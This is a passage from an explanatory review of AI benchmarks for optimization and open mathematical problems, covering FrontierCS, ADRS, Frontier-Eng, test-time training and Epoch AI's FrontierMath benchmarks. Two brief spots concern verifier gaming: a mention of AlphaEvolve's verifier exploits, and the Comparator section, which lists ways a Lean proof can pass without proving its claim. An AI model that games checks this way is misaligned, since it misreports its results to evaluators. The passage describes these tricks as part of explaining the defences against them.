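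Suppose that an expert later finds a strategy with 5,000 queries and the team adopts it as the reference. The same programs would then score differently:

| Queries used | Score with the 6,000-query reference | Score with a 5,000-query reference |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 50 | 40 |
| 7,000 | 75 | 60 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 |

The 5,000-query program would score 125 against the old reference if scores had no maximum. Because they do, nobody can tell from its score that it beat the expert. Mang and colleagues say they may strengthen the references as models catch up, so a model's score could fall even if its programs are as good as before.

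Another task, packing equal squares into a larger square, awards 95 points for matching the human record and up to 5 more for beating it. However, the formula multiplies a program's progress towards the record by 1.1, so a packing that gets only 91% of the way from the obvious size to the record also scores 95.

### Systems tasks

AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS), which Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, is a suite of practical problems in running computer systems. FrontierCS reuses some of them, including choosing routes for transferring data between clouds. Recent comparisons often use four of the ADRS tasks: spreading the work of a language model across processors (EPLB), placing models on processors (PRISM), reordering database queries for a language model (LLM-SQL), and scheduling database transactions.

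Each task has its own scale. The table shows values that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*; higher is better. The Finch models are small models that the team trained on optimization tasks.

| Task | Best human | Starting program | Best AI result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPLB | 0.1265 | 0.1265 | 0.1272 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5) |
| PRISM | 21.89 | 21.89 | 26.26 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
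| LLM-SQL | 0.6920 | 0.6856 | 0.7341 (Finch-8B) |
| Transactions | 2,724.8 | 2,824.9 | 4,761.9 (Finch-4B) |

The transaction result is 1.75 times the human score but only 1.11 times Gemini 3 Pro's score of 4,273.5. The human scores are also weak references. The AI system's starting program already matches the best human score on two tasks and beats it on the transaction task, so any improvement on these three tasks counts as outperforming people.

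Newer systems compete partly on cost. *SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses cheap models for routine attempts and an expensive one only occasionally. On 176 tasks, including four from ADRS, the system matched or beat those built around one expensive model and cost up to 80% less.

### Frontier-Eng and ranking

*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collects 47 engineering tasks, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it, designing a light but strong tower, and speeding up encryption. Each task's contributor supplies a valid but often naive design for the AI system to improve.

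The tasks use units as different as kilograms and megabits per second, and even a percentage score can involve arbitrary choices. One task is to control a data centre to reduce its water use and carbon emissions. If no computing jobs are late or lost, cutting both by 10% scores 100 × √0.1, or about 32, and cutting both by 20% scores about 45.

To compare models across tasks, Chi and colleagues rank them on each task and average the ranks. This requires no reference score, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and adding or removing a model can change the others' ranks.

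Nine models ran inside OpenEvolve for 100 rounds per task. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. GPT-5.4 was best or joint best on 24 tasks and last on 8. However, these figures come from GPT-5.4's second run, and its average rank in the first was 5.68. The paper reports no second run for the other models. Since repeating the test changed GPT-5.4's average rank by more than 2, its lead of 0.09 is weak evidence that it is better than Claude Opus 4.6 at these tasks.

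The same number of attempts can also produce different scores depending on how they are divided into runs. On ten of the tasks, Chi and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b make 256 attempts, divided in different ways. On a scale where the best arrangement scored 1, a single run of 256 attempts scored 1.00, while the best of 16 runs of 16 attempts each scored 0.91.

### Exact objectives and measured ones

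A mathematical construction has the same value on every computer, whereas a program's speed depends on the machine and varies from run to run.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* with kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Their system, TTT-Discover, optimized a kernel for an operation in DeepSeek's language models, and they timed the results on three machines with the same type of AMD processor. A different kernel was fastest on each machine, and none was significantly faster than the best human kernel. On the first machine, the AI kernel averaged 1,669 microseconds and the human one 1,654, with overlapping margins of error.

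The results were much clearer for TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. TTT-Discover's kernel took 2,198 microseconds on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 4,532 for the best human entry. It was also faster on three other processor types, although the system had timed its attempts only on the H100 during the search. The paper claims an improvement of more than 15% on all four, but the time on the B200 fell by only 12%. Organizers of the original competition confirmed that the kernel obeyed the rules. They also warned that it stores some values with reduced precision, which could cause numerical problems in full applications.

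FrontierCS mostly avoids timing noise by using run time and memory as limits rather than as part of the score. However, a program can do well on one set of test cases and badly on another, so its average score still depends on which cases are used. Mang and colleagues therefore provide generators for new cases.

Simulators add another source of error. In Frontier-Eng's battery task, the AI system cannot edit the simulator, but the simulator uses a simplified battery model. A charging plan that scores highly works in that model, but only an experiment can show whether it works in a real battery.

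### Turning benchmark tasks into training material

An automatic score can also serve as a training signal. Lee and colleagues gathered 371 tasks from existing benchmarks into the Finch Collection. It contains 172 programming tasks derived from FrontierCS, 80 on finding formulas that fit scientific data, 47 on numerical algorithms, 35 on heuristic optimization and 28 on mathematical discovery. The remaining 9 cover processor kernels, biological data and searches for constructions. The tasks keep their original scoring scales.

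The team ran OpenEvolve on these tasks with a large Qwen model and recorded each step from one program to the next. After filtering, 156,731 steps remained, and the new program was better in 39% of them. The team then trained smaller Qwen models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to reproduce 30,445 of the successful steps. Including unsuccessful steps in the training could make results worse. On the minimum overlap problem, where lower is better and the starting program already scores 0.495, a model trained on all kinds of steps reached only 0.492, while training on successful steps alone led to 0.3812.

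The abstract reports an average improvement of 10.22% on 22 tasks kept out of training. The main results table covers half of these tasks, and only the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, gains that much there (10.24%). The others gain between 1.56% and 3.40%. Most of the largest model's average gain comes from circle packing, where its score rose by 65%, from 1.17 to 1.94, which is still lower than a simple grid of circles would score. Without that task, its average gain is about 4%.

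The programming results are more convincing. The 9-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 32.5 to 46.0 on six tasks outside the training set, five of them newly added to FrontierCS. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 14.5 to 32.0, but the 8-billion-parameter model barely changed.

### Learning during the test

Other systems train on the problem they are trying to solve. In TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b writes 512 programs, a verifier scores them, and the system adjusts the model's weights to make programs like the successful ones more likely. It does this 50 times, for a total of 25,600 programs, at a cost of about $500 per problem.

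Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes the logarithm of the average of *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is the reward and β controls how much the best results count. Suppose a safe strategy always earns a reward of 1, while a risky one earns 3 in one attempt out of ten and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 1 and 0.3, so ordinary training would favour the safe strategy. With β = 3, TTT-Discover's formula gives 3 for the safe strategy and about 6.7 for the risky one.

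Yuksekgonul and colleagues also generated 25,600 programs with the same model without training it, which shows how much the training helped.

| Problem (lower is better) | Best human | Without training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| TriMul on an H100, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

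On the minimum overlap problem, sampling without training beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 and achieved about 40% of TTT-Discover's improvement over the human record. Training mattered much more for the kernel. TTT-Discover did not beat AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality, and in a past AtCoder programming contest it scored 567,062 points, only slightly above the best human score of 566,997.

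ThetaEvolve had earlier combined this kind of training with evolutionary program search. Wang and colleagues compared versions with and without training, running each three times. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1.521 after 65 rounds with training and 1.549 after 100 rounds without it. Training also gave better averages on the other three problems. Training did not help when a smaller model was rewarded only for correctly formatted edits, so the benefit came from the actual scores.

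ThetaEvolve set its record on the first autocorrelation inequality by starting from AlphaEvolve's solution, and the model's programs mainly made small changes to that solution. TTT-Discover later reached a better value from random starting points.

Score normalization also affects training. For some problems, ThetaEvolve converts the result into a reward using hand-chosen limits. With a small model on the third autocorrelation inequality, changing these limits and the shape of the reward curve improved the average result from 1.654 to 1.641.

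Retraining a large model for every problem takes a lot of compute, so *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes training only a small model that suggests strategies, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the solutions.

### Does the score still measure general ability?

Training on test questions normally invalidates a test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that discovery is different because its aim is "one great solution rather than many good ones on average". They compare their system to a student who learns from failed attempts at a hard assignment. The trained model is only a means of finding that solution, so it doesn't need to be good at anything else.

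This argument is sound for a mathematical record, since training on the problem cannot reveal an answer that nobody has found. It is weaker when the score comes from a fixed set of test cases or a single simulator, because the model may overfit to them.

A score obtained after such training reflects the model, the training method and the budget together, and does not show how well the model would do on another problem. Comparing models in general requires tasks that none of them has trained on, and these are becoming harder to find as suites like FrontierCS supply training data. New test cases prevent a model from memorizing answers, but it may still have trained on the same task.

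Some of what these models learn seems to transfer to other problems. Wang and colleagues applied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on circle packing to two other mathematical problems, without further training. Its average results were clearly better than the original model's, though its best results improved only slightly.

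## FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems that professional mathematicians have seriously tried to solve. Epoch AI built it to find out how significant AI's mathematical results are, which can't be learned from counting broken packing records. Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates the 14-problem pilot to 27 January 2026. The benchmark grew to 50 problems on 31 July. Epoch AI has had to remove problems and change its rules several times, and it explains why in a public changelog.

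### Choosing and rating the problems

Mathematicians propose problems, often from their own research. For the pilot, they also rated how significant a solution would be. For the expanded benchmark, an editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviewed the submissions. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers and chooses the lower tier when in doubt.

| Tier | Definition | Example from the pilot |
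|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | The problem is at least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has wider connections but is no large research programme's priority. | A general construction for certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid Result | A strong specialist would be happy if their typical paper solved problems like this. Few people outside the subfield would pay attention. | Surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points, over number systems where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 |
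| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory would want to understand at least the outline of the solution. | A polynomial with the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it. It could be one of the year's best results. | An algorithm that recognizes knots with unknotting number 1 |

In the pilot, contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, and their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Their estimates of how long the best-qualified person would need for an even chance of success ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years of full-time work. Contributors told Epoch AI that these times might be no better than noise, but most of the records AlphaEvolve broke had no such estimate.

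### Verifiers and test runs

Every problem has its own verifier. The simplest put whole numbers into an equation and check that it holds, while others need specialized mathematical software. Some verifiers accept strong evidence instead of proof. For example, a verifier could require the factors of very large numbers within a short time, which mathematicians believe is impossible without a major discovery. Epoch AI decided against requiring Lean proofs, partly because it didn't want to test skill at formalization as well. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a separate benchmark that does use Lean.

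For the pilot, Epoch AI gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think in their web apps. The models could generally solve the warm-ups, which are easier versions with known solutions. On the real problems, they sometimes kept trying numerical optimization where a new idea was probably needed, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it.

Epoch AI now gives each new flagship model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI four runs per problem, each with up to a million tokens of output. The model can run Python, use a command line and search the web. If the verifier accepts an answer, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page, but it updates its main chart only after a mathematician confirms the solution.

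If a model often solves a problem, at least one of four runs will usually succeed, but four failures don't rule out occasional success. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its runs has a 32% chance of failing all four. In each case described below, people outside Epoch AI obtained the first solution before any such run did.

Anyone can buy access to the verifiers and check as many candidate solutions as they like. Everyone else has to email a solution and wait for a verdict. Access helps most when the verifier is complicated, since on some problems anyone can write an equivalent check in a few minutes. The proceeds help Epoch AI pay mathematicians for new problems. Buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and the problem's contributor, and they share the right to publish it. OpenAI is the only buyer so far. It also funded the original FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI developed Open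 Problems independently and is its sole owner.

### The first solution and its removal

In March 2026, Epoch AI announced the first AI solution to one of its open problems. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the problem came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who could not solve it then or in several later attempts.

The problem is about hypergraphs, which consist of points and a collection of sets of those points. The task is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible such that, whichever sets one chooses, at most *n* points belong to exactly one chosen set, where *n* is a given number. Every point must belong to at least one set in the hypergraph.

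For *n* = 2, the points 1, 2 and 3 with the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} meet these conditions. Choosing either set alone gives a count of 2. Choosing both also gives 2, because point 1 then belongs to two chosen sets and is not counted.

A known recipe works for every *n*. It provides 1 point for *n* = 1. For larger *n*, the number of points is the sum of the values for *n*/2 rounded down and *n*/2 rounded up, plus *n*/2 rounded down. This gives 3 points for *n* = 2, 8 for *n* = 4 and 60 for *n* = 20. The full problem asked for an algorithm that beats these values by a constant factor, starting no later than *n* = 15, and takes at most ten minutes for any *n* up to 100.

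Two easier versions required a single hypergraph with *n* = 20 and at most 20 sets. The warm-up required 64 points, which people already knew how to achieve, and the other required 66, which nobody had achieved. With so few sets, a program can check an answer by going through all 2²⁰ (about a million) selections of sets.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution to the full problem from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* quotes Brian, who confirmed the solution and called it exciting. He had wondered about the same approach, but it seemed hard to work out.

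A reader commented under the announcement that Barreto and Price might have steered the model to the answer, as people unknowingly did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The repeat tests in Epoch AI's standard setup are evidence against this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved the problem in two of four runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in one. Three older models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking) failed every time.

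On 31 July, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum standard of notability. Epoch AI didn't say which condition the problem failed, but it was seven years old and the lowest tier requires ten years. On 5 March, Epoch AI had removed another problem after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. An AI system had produced a solution to that problem too.

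A solution can reveal that a problem was less interesting than it looked, so it makes sense to reconsider the rating at that point. But if solved problems get more scrutiny than unsolved ones, the benchmark will lose AI successes while keeping equally minor problems that are still open. In January, Epoch AI published a list of reservations it might have about future solutions, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later, but the list didn't include low notability.

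### Correct answers that a verifier would reject

AlphaEvolve's verifier exploits were wrong answers that passed a check. Epoch AI has also had to deal with verifiers that might reject correct answers, and on 31 July it removed two problems for this reason. One asked for a surface with many singularities, which are points where the surface isn't smooth. The other was the knot problem from the Breakthrough tier. A knot has unknotting number 1 if it can be untied by passing the string through itself once.

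Epoch AI had already changed the prompt for the surface problem in June, because the verifier could not yet handle what the prompt had called Method C.

As with HorizonMath's screen, wrong rejections are harder to discover than wrong acceptances. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on warm-ups, but these tests show only that a verifier accepts known solutions to easier problems. Nobody can yet test it on a solution to the open problem, and that solution may take a form the programmer didn't expect.

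Limits on time and size can also exclude correct answers. An algorithm for the hypergraph problem could be correct but be rejected for taking eleven minutes. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* requires every coefficient of the polynomial for M23 to have fewer than 100 digits, although a polynomial with longer coefficients would also answer the mathematical question.

### Problems that may have no solution

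In September, Epoch AI removed a problem about Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, whole numbers that appear when mathematicians multiply certain symmetric polynomials. The task was to find a counterexample, but Epoch AI was no longer confident that there was one small enough for the verifier to check.

A problem can therefore be unsolvable because the object does not exist or because it is too large to check. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no acceptable solution for one of these reasons. The estimate combines very rough guesses about the individual problems, and Epoch AI is more confident in the lower figure than in the upper one. For the pilot, it looked for problems that their contributors considered at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. The estimates for the hypergraph and M23 problems were higher, at 95% to 99%.

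Epoch AI excludes problems that mathematicians generally believe have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It keeps some on which there is no consensus, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture, a statement about four-dimensional spheres. If someone proves that a required object does not exist, no verifier can check the proof, so Epoch AI waits for mathematicians to accept it. It then marks the problem as solved by AI if the proof came mainly from AI, and otherwise removes the problem.

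The estimate implies that 30 to 45 out of 50 problems have a solution that a verifier could accept. If a system solved all of these, observers could not tell whether the remaining problems had no such solution or were just too hard for the system. Litt writes in the editors' comments, published by Epoch AI, that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

### A polynomial for M23

In August 2026, people using AI solved two well-known problems from the benchmark. Both answers are easy to check, but AI's share of the credit is much harder to judge.

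M23 is a group of symmetries. Polynomials have symmetries too, which are the ways to rearrange their roots that preserve the relations between them. For example, squaring any of the three roots of *x*³ − 3*x* + 1 and subtracting 2 gives another root. Only three of the six ways to rearrange the roots preserve this relation, and these form the polynomial's Galois group. Programs can compute the Galois group of a given polynomial. The inverse Galois problem is to determine whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients.

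All finite groups are built from simple groups, which come in 18 infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Between 1984 and 1989, mathematicians showed that 25 of these exceptions are Galois groups over the rational numbers, leaving only M23. This group contains 10,200,960 of the roughly 26 sextillion ways to rearrange 23 roots. In *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) present a polynomial whose Galois group is M23. It begins *x*²³ − 184*x*²¹ − 1150*x*²⁰, and its longest coefficients have 14 digits, well within Epoch AI's limit. Their method first produced larger polynomials, which they shortened with a standard program.

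The method is to find three elements that together generate the whole group and whose product is the identity, the element that changes nothing. Each such triple determines a curve from which mathematicians can derive a polynomial. If only one triple of a suitable type exists, apart from relabelling, the curve has equations with rational coefficients. This approach and its variants had worked for the other sporadic groups, but M23 has no type with only one triple.

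The smallest number of triples for M23 is seven. Huang and colleagues expected the seven curves to be interchangeable, like the two square roots of 2, in which case none would have rational equations. They computed the curves numerically with existing software and used PSLQ to identify the exact numbers from their decimal approximations. But one curve did have rational equations, which they call a miracle and cannot explain conceptually. The numerical steps were not rigorous, but the team checked the final polynomial exactly, without AI.

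In January, Epoch AI wrote that finding such a polynomial was beyond any known technique. But the solution used mostly decades-old ideas and a numerical algorithm from 2014. M23's rating as a Major Advance may still be fair, because the rating describes the importance of the result, not the novelty of the method.

The six mathematicians had never worked together before they met at a workshop in May, Chiou reports in *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem*. They finished in less than three months. They used Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out approaches and devise computational strategies. Kyu-Hwan Lee, one of the six, told Chiou that the team could not have worked so efficiently five years ago.

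On 11 August, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. It would have credited AI only if the core ideas had come unambiguously from AI, and it based its decision mainly on the authors' accounts. One author had said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between human and AI reasoning. Another had written that people clearly made some of the most important decisions.

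### A Hadamard matrix of order 668

A day later, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. This one has order 4:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | − | + | − |
| + | + | − | − |
| + | − | − | + |

The Hadamard conjecture, from 1893, is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. Since 2005, the smallest order without a known example had been 668. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* lists only three others up to 1208: 716, 892 and 1132.

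Checking a matrix of order 668 means comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows and confirming that each pair agrees in exactly 334 places. This takes about 149 million sign comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Trying every candidate is impossible because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the matrix.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X, together with matrices for all the other missing orders up to 2000. He said he had found them with two other people and Claude. In *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026), the mathematician Ion Nechita describes checking the matrix on a phone while queuing for eclipse glasses. Nechita dismisses the complaint that Alpöge gave no proof, because anyone can check the matrix, but agrees with critics that not explaining how the team found it is a shortcoming. Nechita guesses that the team combined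 new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing and a program that kept improving its candidates until one was exact.

The result's value as evidence about AI depends on that recipe. It is strong evidence of Claude's mathematical ability if Claude came up with a new construction, but much weaker evidence if people designed the search and Claude wrote the code. Epoch AI's January list of reservations included solutions that owe more to conventional computing than to mathematical insight, but nobody can tell whether that reservation applies here without knowing how much computing the team used.

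The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI did not credit AI for the M23 result, after the team described in detail how it had used AI and admitted that the boundaries were unclear. Yet it credited AI for Alpöge's result, although the announcement credited Claude without describing its contribution. The announcement alone does not make it "unambiguously clear" that AI supplied the core ideas there either. Epoch AI has said it will change the verdict if the team reports that people contributed significantly to those ideas. Relying on authors' accounts can favour teams that disclose less. Anthropic also has an interest in Claude getting the credit.

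### The "human + AI" label

On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where it believes AI was instrumental but did not solve the problem by itself. It said that people had solved several problems by directing AI through repeated rounds of work, and that they probably wouldn't have succeeded without AI. Under the old policy, Epoch AI counted such results as human solutions.

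M23 seems to fit the new description, but Epoch AI's changelog does not list the relabelled problems. Epoch AI suggests counting the new category as AI when solutions must be divided into human and AI ones. If M23 was relabelled, its solution has gone from counting as human to counting as AI without any new information about who did what.

The new label is more accurate than a forced choice between two labels, but applying it requires judging what people would have achieved without AI. Epoch AI can judge this only by asking the people involved, who may not know.

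### Records, percentages and the current tally

Some problems ask for an improvement on an existing record. Epoch AI marks such a problem as solved once anyone breaks the original record. It may continue to test AI systems against the new record, but by default it doesn't count those results. It chose these problems because people had made significant efforts to beat the original records, and nobody has yet made a comparable effort to beat the new ones. If every improvement counted, the small successive gains on the 26-circle packing would have counted as several discoveries. If an AI system breaks a record with a simple improvement that people had overlooked, Epoch AI promises to say so on the problem's page.

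Epoch AI does not give AI systems percentage scores either. It retires solved problems, so each new model is tested on a different set. A percentage would also depend heavily on which model came out first. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve the hypergraph problem, but the repeat tests showed that three other models could solve it too.

On 31 July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI had solved three problems across the whole benchmark. Days earlier, David Turturean had solved a Solid Result problem about a group that describes the symmetries of all polynomials over the 2-adic numbers, mainly using GPT-5.6 Pro. At about the same time, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had not solved any problem in the top two tiers.

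The Hadamard matrix brings the total to four, or five if M23 counts as an AI solution. The true total could be higher, because Epoch AI may have relabelled other human solutions in September. It could also be one lower, if the three in July still included the hypergraph problem.

Epoch AI hopes that the benchmark will provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics, since reports of individual successes don't show how many comparable problems remain unsolved. Four or five solutions among about 50 problems is useful for that purpose, although removing problems changes the denominator. The figure is not a success rate for AI systems, because Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website on 27 June and people who try a problem with their own AI setup don't have to report failures.

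## FrontierMath Erdős: open conjectures checked as formal proofs

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof rather than an object, so a verifier for constructions can't check their solutions. The alternative is to state the problem in Lean and ask for a formal proof of the statement or its negation. Epoch AI did this for 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark it released on 1 September 2026. In the first run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and four other models settled none.

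### Conjectures that no single object can settle

Problem 1 on the list dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* different positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has this property, and its largest number is smaller. Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, however many numbers the set has. For four numbers, 2^*n* is 16, so the first set gives a fraction of 8/16 and the second 7/16. The best earlier construction gave about 0.22.

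A verifier for constructions could test any particular set and reward a lower fraction, but no finite number of sets could refute the conjecture. Refuting it requires a proof that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero. GPT-6 Astra found such a proof, but it exceeded the benchmark's budget.

A single object could settle some of the other conjectures, such as Erdős's question about convex polygons, which was also in the AlphaEvolve study. A search for polygons can only refute that conjecture, but a system working in Lean can also prove it. A false conjecture is still a fair task, because a disproof counts as much as a proof. The task is impossible only if neither the conjecture nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms.

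### How Bloom chose the problems

Thomas Bloom runs erdosproblems.com, which listed 1,217 of Erdős's problems when the benchmark came out, 652 of them unsolved. He had criticized the use of his site as a measure of AI progress because the problems differ so much in difficulty. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques.

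For the benchmark, he picked the open problems he found most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", but most of the problems have received much attention over the past few decades, which makes them a much stronger test than most record tables. According to Epoch AI, he roughly estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

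Some of the conjectures are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers that have the same property as the marks of a Golomb ruler, so one new idea might settle several. Three others come from one problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each value, so a proof of any one would settle all three.

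Fifty of the Lean statements come from *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no human help or internet access, but it can use Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

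### What Comparator checks

Lean can compile a file that doesn't prove what its author claims. The author may have left a gap with the placeholder "sorry", assumed the conjecture as an axiom, or redefined one of its terms so that it becomes trivial. Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean, guards against such tricks. It starts from a trusted copy of the conjecture and does the following:

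1. It compiles the trusted copy and the submission in an isolated environment, so that code hidden in the submission can't change the verdict.
2. It compares the two statements, together with every definition they depend on, and rejects any difference.
3. It looks up which axioms the proof uses and allows only Lean's three standard ones. A "sorry" shows up as an extra axiom, so the proof fails.
4. It runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks each logical step.

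The same program checks all 68 conjectures, so Epoch AI doesn't need to write a verifier for each one, unlike for its other collection of open problems. A bug in the kernel, Comparator or the isolation could still let a false proof through, though Epoch AI expects this to be very rare.

### First results

In the official run, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored 0%. Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra and also let it make further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These attempts don't count towards its score, but they brought the number of problems it solved to five. The table covers all of Astra's attempts, as *FrontierMath Erdős* reports them.

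| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose selections all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
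| 571 | Growth rates of graphs that avoid a given graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 make up the official score. In problem 126, one takes *n* different positive whole numbers, adds every pair, and counts the primes that divide at least one of the sums. For 1, 3 and 5, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, so the primes are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that this count grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra showed that the count grows at least as fast as √*n*.

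Problem 74 is about infinite graphs. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that joined vertices always differ. Suppose that any *n* vertices of a graph, with the edges between them, can be made bipartite by removing at most *f*(*n*) edges, where *f* grows without limit. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that, however slowly *f* grows, some such graph would need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that if *f* grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough.

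The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices, where a tree is a connected graph without cycles. The proof counts the ways to order the vertices and then pick a later vertex joined to the first. If the graph has *m* edges, there are 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways. If the graph is missing some tree with *k* vertices, then by induction there are at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways. Dividing both numbers by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a graph with more edges must contain every such tree. Mathematicians had proved many special cases but had not found this argument.

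The 3% score depends on a cost correction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated the model's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that ran to the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI recalculated the costs and kept only solutions that had cost at most $300, which removed the $405 disproof of problem 1. This doesn't fully repair the run, because the model had planned its work using a budget display that still showed about $140 left after it had spent $300.

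Even so, a second run would probably give a similar score. Every attempt at problems 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300. Astra made two to five complete attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved. Larger budgets helped, but they were expensive. The official run cost about $20,000, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and added three solutions.

### From 2 solutions to 17

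According to the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Erdős*, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October. This count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Epoch AI lists solutions from its official runs separately from those found in its other attempts or outside the organization. It plans to keep testing new models under the original rules.

The two figures differ partly because Epoch AI relaxed the limits on budget and number of attempts, which raised the same version of Astra from two solutions to five. Stronger systems also contributed solutions. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the benchmark's problems at once. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI attributed them to the unreleased model behind its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI describes that model as "significantly more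 capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

The 25% figure shows how quickly problems on the list are being solved, but like the tally for Epoch AI's other collection, it is not any system's success rate. Terence Tao lists unreported failures as one shortcoming of most evidence about AI and mathematics. The 3% figure is the success rate of only one model at one price.

Memorized solutions can't explain any of the official results so far. The latest published training cutoff of any model tested by the end of October was June 2026, before any of the problems had been solved. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

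### Easier conjectures in OEIS Open

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses nearly the same test on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A Google DeepMind team had collected them for its proof-search system, AlphaProof Nexus. The team started with 2,649 open conjectures, told Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous, and had a Gemini-based agent translate them into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons.

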